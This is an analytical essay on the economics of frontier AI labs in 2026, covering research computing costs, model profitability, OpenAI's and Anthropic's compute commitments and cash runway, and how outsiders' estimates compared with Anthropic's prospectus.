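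Final runs are a minority of research computing at other labs too. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs that disclosed their research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 9.6 percent of research computing at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. An outsider who knows the cost of a lab's final runs can therefore estimate its whole research computing bill by multiplying that cost by between four and ten. This range is wide and rests on three labs, two of which spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI.

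Estimates of the final run's cost may themselves be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), said that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the formula above, a run of that size would cost a few hundred million dollars at most.

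That conversion assumes ordinary utilization. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practices tasks and receives scores. Chips run much less efficiently during this stage, and at 5 percent utilization, 10²⁶ operations would cost $1.1 billion. Another user replied that Anthropic said "most" models, so its largest ones may well exceed the limit.

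There are two reasons not to lower estimates of OpenAI's spending based on this. First, Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so its figures may not apply to OpenAI. Second, a lab can spend less on final runs without spending less on research overall. If it spent $5 billion on research computing and its final runs cost half as much as outsiders thought, it must have spent more on experiments than they thought.

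Research spending can also be estimated by subtracting inference costs from a lab's total computing budget. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Subtracting the $14.1 billion that OpenAI projected for inference leaves about $36 billion for research. The same calculation for 2025 gives $8.3 billion, which is less than OpenAI owed Microsoft alone for research that year, so the method can be off by a fifth or more.

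### Profitable models at an unprofitable company

Amodei's defense of spending on this scale is that a lab can lose money every year even though each of its models earns a profit. He set it out in August 2025 in a podcast interview, Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes the figures, which Amodei invented for the purpose:

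| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the previous year's model | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Training the next model | −0.1 | −1 | −10 |
| Company's result | −0.1 | −0.8 | −8 |

Each model brings in twice what it cost to train, but the next one costs ten times as much, so the company's loss keeps growing. The example leaves out the cost of serving customers (inference). If that took half the revenue, each model would only break even. At the 43 percent gross margin in OpenAI's 2025 accounts, the $1 billion model's $2 billion in revenue would leave only $0.86 billion to cover its training.

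In February 2026 Amodei gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a version that includes inference. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion of revenue and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. In the year it earns that revenue, the company also spends $10 billion on the next model, so it loses $7 billion that year.

Let k be the gross profit a model earns for each dollar of its training cost, and g the factor by which training costs grow from one model to the next. A model makes money if k is greater than 1, but the company makes money only if k is greater than g. In Amodei's second example, k is 3 and g is 10. The company would break even if training costs tripled each time instead.

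A rough test using OpenAI's accounts treats one year's research spending as the investment and the next year's gross profit as the return. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research in 2024 and earned $5.57 billion of gross profit in 2025, so k was about 0.7. Research spending grew 2.5 times. On these figures, OpenAI was losing money on its models as well as on the company as a whole, which agrees with what Sevilla and colleagues found for GPT-5. The test may understate the return because research from 2024 may go on earning money after 2025, but it also leaves out $5.73 billion of sales and marketing, which would reduce the return.

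Counting only the cost of the final training run would make k look several times higher. Much of the disagreement about whether models are profitable is therefore about how much of a lab's other research spending should count as a cost of each model.

Patel objected that training the next model is part of the cost of selling the current one. He said a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months, then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. In Amodei's example, the model earns $250 million a month after inference and takes four months to earn back its training cost. If those margins lasted only two months, the model would lose $500 million. In the formula, a lab can't lower g and expect k to stay the same.

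Several facts support Patel. Epoch AI found that models which run on a personal computer can match the frontier within a year, and concluded that a lab would struggle to keep its market advantage if its model didn't improve. Dubach adds that open models may shorten the time a lab can charge a premium. Rival labs can respond even faster. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sold well in September 2026, partly because it cost less per task than Anthropic's best model, but that Anthropic released a strong, cheaper model 19 days later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many labs' models, GPT-6 Astra had taken 23.9 percent of estimated spending about two weeks after its release, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken 5.9 percent at the same point.

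OpenRouter data probably exaggerates how quickly customers leave, since the service is designed for switching between models. OpenAI's total run rate stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, even as stronger rivals appeared. Losing the lead seems to have stopped OpenAI's growth without yet reducing its sales, so two months is probably too short a time for customers to leave a company with more than 100 million paying users.

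Amodei accepted that a lab can't stop training, but argued that training costs will eventually level off because computing can't grow threefold a year forever in an economy that grows far more slowly. He expects three or four large labs to survive, as in cloud computing, where high entry costs keep prices above the cost of service. He had earlier described a worse outcome on the Cheeky Pint podcast, in which models stop improving and labs are left with one very expensive investment that never pays off.

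Suppose a lab in Amodei's steady state buys $100 billion of computing a year and uses half for research. The other half serves customers who pay $150 billion, so the lab has a gross margin of 67 percent and makes $50 billion before other costs. In general, such a lab covers its computing bill if its gross margin is higher than the share of computing it uses for research. But it has to buy the computing before it knows how much it will sell. If customers need only half the inference it planned for, revenue drops to $75 billion, research uses three quarters of the computing, and the lab loses $25 billion before other costs.

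OpenAI fails this test in 2026. Research takes about 72 percent of its $50 billion computing budget, by the subtraction above, and its projected inference margin is 53 percent. At that margin, it would need $50 billion a year in sales to cover the computing bill, leaving nothing for staff, marketing or Microsoft's share. Its revenue run rate has reached that level, but its forecasts imply that total spending will rise by another $65 billion in 2027.

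## Adding up computing commitments and the money available to meet them

Much of the spending that OpenAI forecasts for 2027 and later is for computing it has already agreed to buy. Headlines about these agreements usually give one huge number, which may be the amount the lab must pay regardless or only the most it could choose to spend.

### How to read a headline deal

Some announced deals aren't binding. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but ended up with a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

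How much a signed contract commits a lab to spend depends on whether the lab must pay for computing it doesn't use and how soon it can cancel. Anthropic's ten-year contract with Amazon requires it to spend at least $110.0 billion or pay the difference. Its agreements with SpaceX are for more, up to $120.5 billion, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The rent Anthropic pays SpaceX will reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, up from $1.25 billion in the original contract. If Anthropic gave notice as early as it could, it would pay SpaceX less than $20 billion from December onward, far below the Amazon minimum.

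*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that computing costs about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. A lab that wants to be able to leave a contract quickly may therefore pay two to four times as much for computing.

A contract's yearly cost also depends on how long it runs. OpenAI's Amazon contract is worth $138 billion over eight years, or about $17 billion a year. Its Oracle contract is worth about $300 billion, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that it would run for roughly five years from 2027. That is about $60 billion a year, so the Oracle contract is about twice as large in total but costs about three and a half times as much each year.

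Payments usually begin only when the supplier delivers the capacity, which may be years after the deal is announced. OpenAI has secured up to 8 gigawatts at a site in Pike County, Ohio, but the first 0.8 gigawatts are due in 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

The last thing to establish is who pays for construction. OpenAI has committed $20 billion to a data center project in Georgia, according to 东方财富网's *随着计算力度的提升 OpenAI计划云支出达到7500亿美元* (2026), and it will need that cash during construction. Oracle, by contrast, borrows to build data centers and recovers the money from OpenAI's later payments. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reported Oracle's assurance in November. "Fully funded" meant that Oracle had the money to build, which isn't evidence that OpenAI will have the money to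 pay.

Some suppliers may fail to build at all. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either include a right to cancel or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site. For example, $34.9 billion of its contract with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on the building. Anthropic would then owe less but also have less computing to sell.

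### How one deal gets counted twice

Anthropic leases some of its chips from a company that exists only for that purpose. The company borrows about $35 billion to buy Google's AI chips, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt. Cape Fear Advisors found parts of this arrangement in the filings of four other companies. Someone who added the debt, the guarantee and $35 billion of rent would get $99 billion, because they would be counting the same $35 billion of chips more than once.

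Subcontracting can also cause double counting. Microsoft rents some of its AI chips from other companies, so a lab's payment to Microsoft and Microsoft's payment to those companies may be for the same chips. Suppliers' order books overlap with the labs' commitments too. In September, Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion of contracted future sales, including Anthropic's $110 billion.

### What OpenAI has agreed to buy

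OpenAI's contracts come to $730.4 billion at face value, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Three suppliers account for nearly all of it:

| Supplier | $ billion | Period | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about 300 | About five years from 2027 | 6 gigawatts, mostly still in development |
| Microsoft | 250 | No schedule disclosed | Part of the October 2025 restructuring |
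| Amazon | 138 | Eight years | Includes 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips |
| Others, by subtraction | about 42 | Various | – |

Most of these contracts have no public cancellation terms, so nobody outside can say how much of the $730 billion OpenAI must pay.

The similar figure of $750 billion is a different measure, OpenAI's forecast of its spending on computing through 2030. 鲍 and 张 compare it with an earlier forecast of $600 billion in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. Some of the contracts run past 2030, so the forecast must include computing that OpenAI has not yet signed for or has not disclosed. A July presentation put the cost at $856 billion, but Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this figure also covers "infrastructure" and may not be comparable.

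There is no public year-by-year schedule for this spending. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, which leaves $700 billion for 2027 through 2030, or an average of $175 billion a year. At a constant growth rate, spending would have to rise about 57 percent a year, reaching roughly $300 billion in 2030.

### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic's prospectus gives much better detail. On 2 November it put its purchase commitments and leases, signed as of and after 30 September, at $895.4 billion:

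| Supplier | $ billion | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud services | at least 121.3 | April 2026 – July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 – April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 – June 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
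| Nscale and Lambda, by subtraction | about 85 | – | Partly depends on the suppliers' finance and sites |
| Chip leases, buildings, power and the rest, by subtraction | about 414 | Up to 2045 | Varies |

The last row is approximate because Anthropic's total may include less than the maximum for SpaceX. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, but it left this estimate out of its table of commitments.

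Eight days later Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the dates, from which the yearly averages follow:

| Period | $ billion | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 – 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The heaviest payments therefore come between late 2027 and 2030. Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 works out to $68 billion a year, so the company couldn't meet those payments from today's sales even if it had no other costs.

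Half of the total falls after 2030, partly because buildings and power plants outlast chips. Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom run for five years, but some of its power and data center contracts run for twenty, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of these contracts also require Anthropic to pay for fuel, with no cap on the cost. Anthropic will still owe money for these sites after their first chips are obsolete, and it will have to pay for new chips if it wants to keep using the sites.

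### Why Anthropic's totals range from $475 billion to $895 billion

The published totals cover different kinds of contract. The lowest is $475 billion, for cloud services alone, in Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Adding chip leases raises it to as much as $750 billion. Tully's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* totals seven contracts for cloud services and equipment at $630 billion, about 70 percent of it non-cancelable. The $895.4 billion also covers other leases.

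The total also depends on when it was calculated. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, published in September before the prospectus, counted only the deals known at the time. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion in minimum payments. Rijo noted that the minimum for Google alone rose by $6.8 billion between the first two versions of the prospectus.

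Some totals also mix minimum and maximum amounts. Kahn wrote that Anthropic had pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That is the sum of the four suppliers' amounts in the first prospectus, but SpaceX's $120.5 billion is a maximum. The minimum for the other three was $269.4 billion.

The $70.7 billion due within twelve months is the first figure to consider when judging whether Anthropic can survive a bad year. The $895.4 billion is more useful for working out how much the company has to grow.

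### The money on the other side

Anthropic can easily cover its commitments for the next year. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion from existing credit lines, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Its stock market listing and a simultaneous private share sale then raised nearly $120 billion, by 虎嗅网's count. The total is about $267 billion, almost four times what falls due by September 2027. But Anthropic expects to owe $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so at least $185 billion has to come from customers or new investors.

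Anthropic owes about $6.2 billion of principal on its convertible notes, all of which Amazon holds. It recorded the notes in September as a debt of $130.5 billion, nearly as much as its cash and investments, but the rest of that figure is the value of the shares that Amazon could receive. Chip leases are also a form of finance, since someone else buys the chips, but they bring in no cash, and the rent is already among Anthropic's commitments.

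OpenAI has also raised a great deal of money, but now finds it harder to raise more. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026), it announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The round had grown to $122 billion by the end of March. Amazon agreed to pay only $15 billion at first, and the other $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions.

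In September, OpenAI sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. At the end of October, it cut the target to about $20 billion as some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). The valuation fell to $1.25 trillion. By early December, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time. A financial adviser said that not one wealthy client had shown interest, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

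A general fall in AI shares, including a sharp drop on the day of OpenAI's October deadline, may explain some of the reluctance. But Anthropic raised about ten times as much a few weeks later, so investors were still willing to fund AI labs. They seem to have been more doubtful about OpenAI, or at least about its price.

### When a supplier is also an investor

In **circular financing**, a supplier invests in a lab that then buys the supplier's products. Amazon's April 2026 agreements with Anthropic show how it works:

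1. Anthropic promises to spend at least $110.0 billion on Amazon's computing over ten years.
2. Amazon buys about $5.0 billion of Anthropic's shares.
3. Amazon offers up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.
4. Anthropic pays Amazon for the computing, and Amazon records the payments as revenue.
5. Amazon receives more shares when Anthropic draws the extra money, up to 12 percent of the company. It lends any amount above that limit without interest.

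There is a good case that this is ordinary supplier credit. Carmakers also lend money to their customers, and people don't take those loans as a sign that the customers don't want the cars. Amazon's $20 billion would cover only 18 percent of Anthropic's minimum purchases. The other $90 billion has to come from elsewhere, and Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the latest quarter. Amazon also gets a valuable stake in Anthropic for its money. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon values its whole stake, including earlier investments, at $238.7 billion.

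Critics worry that Amazon's investment in Anthropic makes demand for computing look stronger than it is. If Amazon paid too much for Anthropic's shares and Anthropic paid too much for computing in return, Amazon's revenue would make its cloud business look stronger than it is. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because the two companies agreed to both deals in the same month. The milestones also give Anthropic a reason to take more capacity than it would otherwise choose. Telecom equipment makers financed their own customers in the late 1990s and lost billions when many of those customers failed.

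How much the lab's own customers pay would settle the argument. Anthropic does fairly well by this measure, since its revenue for one quarter was almost as large as everything Amazon offered in April. OpenAI's case is weaker, because Amazon's $50 billion investment equals 36 percent of what OpenAI has agreed to spend with Amazon, and Nvidia is backing the first phase of the Ohio site with up to $105 billion. OpenAI does have real demand, since only 9 percent of its 2025 revenue came from SoftBank and Microsoft, but that demand may not grow enough to pay for everything OpenAI has ordered.

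Funding from suppliers can also fall when a lab needs it most. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion on top of the $10 billion it invested in March, but Google can defer the money tied to revenue targets. If Anthropic's sales fell, it could lose revenue and Google's funding at the same time. Nvidia may also find it harder to support OpenAI. In November, the rating agency S&P put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade, according to 虎嗅网.

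### How long OpenAI's cash would last

OpenAI doesn't publish its cash balance, so the calculation has to start from an estimate. It had about $25 billion at the end of 2025. Adding the $122 billion round and the $11 billion from the current one, then subtracting the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026, gives:

$25 billion + $122 billion + $11 billion − $45 billion = $113 billion

If OpenAI keeps burning $45 billion a year, this will last two and a half years, until about July 2029.

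But the computing bill will grow as contracts start. Suppose it rises 57 percent a year, the pace needed to reach $750 billion of spending by 2030, and revenue and all other costs grow equally fast. Cash burn then grows at the same rate, and the cash runs out in about May 2028. OpenAI's revenue in 2027 would be about $55 billion, slightly more than its present run rate, so the sales assumption isn't extreme.

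OpenAI's own forecast, with burn of $40 billion in 2027, is more cheerful. The last column below spreads the $193 billion that it leaves for 2028 to 2030 in equal percentage steps:

| $ billion | Constant burn | Burn grows with computing | OpenAI's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of 2026 | 113 | 113 | 113 |
| Burn in 2027 | 45 | 71 | 40 |
| Burn in 2028 | 45 | 111 | 50 |
| Cash runs out | July 2029 | May 2028 | May 2029 |

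The starting balance could be much too high. If OpenAI hasn't yet received Amazon's conditional $35 billion, it has only $78 billion, which would last until September 2028 if burn stays constant or January 2028 if it rises. OpenAI would also need to raise money well before its balance reached zero, since few suppliers would extend credit to a customer with a month of cash left.

The $9 billion still missing from the current round would pay for only about ten weeks at constant burn, or one month at the 2028 rate in the rising case. The listing planned for the first half of 2027 matters far more. If OpenAI raised $120 billion from it, about as much as Anthropic did, its cash would last until early 2032 with constant burn, but only until about April 2029 with rising burn.

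### Estimates of the funding gap

Published estimates of how much OpenAI still needs are hard to compare, because some give total cash burn and others subtract the money it already has. In May 2026 OpenAI projected that it would burn $305 billion from 2026 to 2030, and in July it lowered this to $278 billion. Its 2025 cash balance and this year's two funding rounds total $158 billion, which leaves a gap of $147 billion under the May projection and $120 billion under the July one. If OpenAI instead burned $45 billion every year over that period, the gap would be $67 billion.

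Analysts at the bank HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would need to raise at least $207 billion by 2030. The estimate accounted for the money OpenAI already had, but not for its later $122 billion funding round, which covered a large part of the $207 billion.

If OpenAI's cash burn kept growing along with its computing spending until 2030, the gap would be more than $500 billion. OpenAI doesn't forecast this because it expects revenue to grow tenfold, to $350 billion in 2030, much faster than its computing bill.

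OpenAI's forecasts also depend on partners paying for much of the construction, as Stan pointed out, which is how the computing forecast could rise while the cash burn forecast fell. If lenders became less willing to finance data centers for OpenAI, it would have to pay for more of the construction itself or do without the capacity. Its funding gap could widen even if its sales met the forecast.

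## Checking the estimates against Anthropic's prospectus

Nobody can check most estimates of OpenAI's costs and cash until it publishes accounts. The same was true of Anthropic until its prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. By then, outsiders had spent months estimating its finances from leaks, run rates and other companies' filings. In June, *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) arranged the public information in the order of a prospectus and listed the gaps that only the real one could fill. The prospectus and its amendment of 2 November show how close the outsiders' estimates came.

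### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, while its operating result went from a loss to a profit and back to a loss:

| 2026, $ billion | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 | 18.81 |
| All other operating costs | 3.01 | 5.03 | 7.66 | 15.69 |
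| Operating result | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 | −1.26 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% | – |
| Computing per dollar of revenue | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 | $0.57 |

Sacra and Rijo report most of these figures from the amended filing. The split of computing costs between the first two quarters is calculated from Tully's report that Anthropic took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. The adjusted margins exclude stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations.

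A projection based on Anthropic's 2025 results would have greatly overstated its 2026 loss. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a leaked draft of the prospectus showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. Revenue that year was $4.59 billion. If the loss had grown in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would have lost about $58 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but it lost $1.26 billion. Its revenue was 13 times higher than in the same months of 2025, while its computing costs were only 4.3 times higher.

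### How the leaks and forecasts did

The best-known estimates came from figures that Anthropic showed investors while raising money in May. Quartz (2026) collected these figures from *The Wall Street Journal* and Reuters. Bloomberg later obtained second-quarter figures, reported in Lipschultz and Metz (2026), *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*. It also obtained third-quarter figures, which Mowshowitz quoted a few days before the amendment.

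| | Estimate | Filed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Jan–Mar | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion | 1% too high |
| Revenue, Apr–Jun, projected in May | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion | 6% too low |
| Revenue, Apr–Jun, leaked in August | Over $11.5 billion | $11.56 billion | Almost none |
| Revenue, Jul–Sep | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion | 1% too low |
| Operating profit, Apr–Jun, projected in May | $559 million | $974 million | 43% too low |
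| Adjusted margin, Jul–Sep | 11% | 15% | 4 points too low |
| Computing per dollar of revenue, Jan–Mar | $0.71 | $0.72 | Almost none |
| Computing per dollar of revenue, Apr–Jun, projected in May | $0.56 | $0.48 | 8 cents too high |

Leaked revenue figures for a finished quarter were accurate to within about 1 percent. The May projection for the second quarter was also reasonably accurate, given that sales were growing faster than almost anyone had planned for.

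The profit estimates were much less accurate, and the table may understate the error. PitchBook said that the $559 million projection excluded pay in shares. If so, it should be compared with adjusted profit, which was 19 percent of revenue, or about $2.2 billion. That is four times the projection. Revenue was about $0.65 billion higher than Anthropic had projected, and adjusted costs were about $1 billion lower. Neither error is large next to $11.6 billion of sales, but both added to profit, which was projected to be far smaller than sales.

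PitchBook forecast that Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be $35 billion to $44 billion. Anthropic had almost reached the bottom of that range by September. If its sales stay level in the last quarter, the total will be about $50 billion.

### Run rates against recorded revenue

In late May Anthropic announced a run rate of $47 billion. Its accounts now make it possible to check that figure with the growth formula. Revenue grew 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, so g is 0.893, and the annual pace at the end of June was:

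P = 4 × $11.56 billion × 0.893 / (1 − 1/2.442) = about $70 billion

Anthropic announced its run rate on 28 May, 33 days before the quarter ended. At the same growth rate, the pace that day would have been about $51 billion. But Anthropic calculates most of its run rate from the previous four weeks of usage, when the pace averaged about $44 billion. The announced figure is between the two, so the accounts give no reason to think that Anthropic exaggerated.

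The $70 billion is probably too high, because the next quarter averaged only $68 billion a year. Growth must have slowed sharply around the start of July, but the formula assumes no such slowdown. The estimate for late May is more reliable because it is closer to the middle of the quarter, where the pace has to be near the quarter's average.

Outsiders before the filing had to work in the other direction, from run rates to revenue. PitchBook listed run rates of $1 billion in late 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion in April 2026. Treating the April figure as the pace on the first of the month, and extending the growth between then and 28 May to the end of June, gives these results:

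| Period | Run rate at start and end, $ billion | Revenue by the formula, $ billion | Filed revenue, $ billion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 and 9 | 3.6 | 4.59 | 21% too low |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 9 and 30 | 4.4 | 4.73 | 8% too low |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 30 and 61 | 11.0 | 11.56 | 5% too low |

The estimate for 2025 is the weakest because it assumes a constant growth rate for all twelve months. It is still much better than treating the $9 billion run rate as the year's revenue, which would have been almost twice the true figure.

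All three estimates are too low, partly because a four-week total lags behind a fast-growing business. Correcting the last one for that lag raises it to $11.9 billion, which is 3 percent too high. Dividing the $47 billion run rate by four is simpler and slightly more accurate. It gives $11.75 billion, which is close because the four weeks to 28 May were centered on 14 May, almost exactly the middle of the quarter. For a lab growing this fast, an outsider may need only a run rate from two thirds of the way through a quarter to estimate that quarter's revenue.

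Anthropic's own forecast was less accurate than any of these estimates. The company expected a run rate of $50 billion by the end of June, but Morningstar's interviewee said Anthropic had reported more than $65 billion in July.

The formula also gives a misleading run rate of about $82 billion for the end of September, based on the third quarter's 47 percent growth. If the run rate was already about $65 billion in July, a quarterly average of $68 billion implies only $71 billion to $77 billion by the end of September, depending on the date of the July figure. Most of the 47 percent reflects growth that had happened by early July. Sacra estimates that the run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October.

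Run rates also don't show how long the revenue will last. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, some of which Anthropic will lose if it enforces its rules. Outsiders using the usual methods would not have found this.

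### What computing costs reveal about gross margin

In June PitchBook estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent by subtracting projected computing costs of 56 cents from each dollar of revenue. The same calculation with the figures in the prospectus gives 52 percent for the second quarter and 42 percent for the third.

These aren't gross margins, because the computing costs include research. Sacra's profile, which draws on the amended filing, gives no gross margin, so there is no filed figure to compare with PitchBook's estimate.

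The subtraction gives a rough minimum for gross margin. Serving customers can't have cost more than all of Anthropic's computing, so the gross margin for the second quarter was probably at least 52 percent, unless support staff and other delivery costs were large. PitchBook's estimate of 44 percent therefore looks too low. The minimum is consistent with SemiAnalysis' estimate that the margin on inference had passed 70 percent by the spring. At 70 percent, serving customers would have taken about $3.5 billion of the quarter's computing, leaving $2.1 billion for research, though the filing doesn't confirm that split.

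Press accounts of the first half of 2026 seem to disagree about costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) exactly matches the figure obtained by subtracting the third quarter from Sacra's nine-month total. Another reported figure is $9.7 billion for research alone. The two figures must overlap, because they add up to $18.6 billion and Anthropic's operating costs for the half were only $17.0 billion.

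The likely explanation is that the two figures cover much of the same spending but classify it differently. The computing figure covers computing for any purpose, while the research figure presumably covers only research, including researchers' pay and the computing they used. The $8.945 billion figure is the right one for estimating how much computing Anthropic bought. If the $9.7 billion figure is also correct, everything else, including serving customers, cost $7.3 billion, or 45 percent of revenue, so the gross margin for the half was at least 55 percent.

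### Why the net loss reached $80.7 billion

Revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for about $72.4 billion of Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026. Apart from the small operating loss, the remaining $7.7 billion came from other non-operating items, presumably including financing costs.

The notes had the same effect in the next quarter, when revaluation made up $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) said that Anthropic "lost $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion". This is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the company spent $40 billion in three months. Its operating costs were $17.5 billion, some of which used no cash.

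Mowshowitz dismissed the first-half loss on the grounds that the notes were "already de facto converted" into shares. That is reasonable for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but the conversion still hurts the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the noteholders have their shares.

A fall in Anthropic's valuation would turn the charge into a gain. If the valuation fell by a fifth while the $130.5 billion of notes were still outstanding, the notes would lose roughly $26 billion of value, and Anthropic could report a large net profit in a quarter when its business was getting worse.

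### Why the third quarter showed an operating loss

The operating loss of $567 million excludes the notes, but it can also mislead because it includes a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Anthropic attributed the loss to this charge and to $5.0 billion of short-term computing, but Rijo's headline mentions only the computing. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5 percent of revenue, almost the same margin as in the second quarter.

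Short-term computing still hurt the quarter's results. Total computing costs rose by 10 cents per dollar of revenue, and the adjusted margin, which excludes the donations, fell by four percentage points. Only part of the $5.0 billion spent on short-term computing was extra, because Anthropic would also have paid for the same capacity under longer contracts. If short-term capacity costs two to four times as much as capacity under those contracts, as Cape Fear Advisors' figures suggest, the premium was between $2.5 billion and $3.8 billion.

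Lower prices also reduced the margin. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18 percent instead of 15. They would probably have bought less, so lower prices probably reduced the margin by less than 3 percentage points.

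Anthropic's second quarter looked better than it should have because SpaceX charged it a reduced fee in May and June. PitchBook had warned in June that the reduced fee might be making Anthropic's costs look low, and that the third quarter would be the real test. At the full rate, Anthropic would have paid about $1 billion more for those two months. That would have raised second-quarter computing costs to about 57 cents per dollar of revenue, close to the third quarter's 58, and eliminated the operating profit.

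This partly supports Zitron's argument, as Smalera reports it, that the projected profit reflected favorable accounting for computing rather than a lasting margin. But the fee was low because SpaceX was still bringing the capacity online, so Anthropic was also getting less capacity. Even at 57 cents, its computing costs would have been well below the first quarter's 72 cents.

### What carries over to OpenAI

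Leaked revenue figures for finished quarters are fairly trustworthy if it is clear which sales they include. Anthropic reported gross revenue in both its run rate and its accounts, so outsiders could compare the two directly. For OpenAI, outsiders first have to find out whether a figure is gross or net, as the confusion between $50 billion and $70 billion showed.

Leaks of OpenAI's losses should be more accurate, in percentage terms, than leaks of Anthropic's profit. The May projection of Anthropic's adjusted profit was too low by about 14 percent of revenue, which made it a quarter of the actual figure. An error equal to the same share of revenue would change OpenAI's third-quarter adjusted loss of $10.9 billion by about $1.4 billion, or 13 percent.

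PitchBook's subtraction is almost useless for OpenAI because research and free users take up too much of its computing. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is larger than its expected revenue, so the minimum gross margin comes out below zero. Anthropic's computing costs are tied more closely to its sales, because 79 percent of its nine-month revenue came from customers who pay for what they use.

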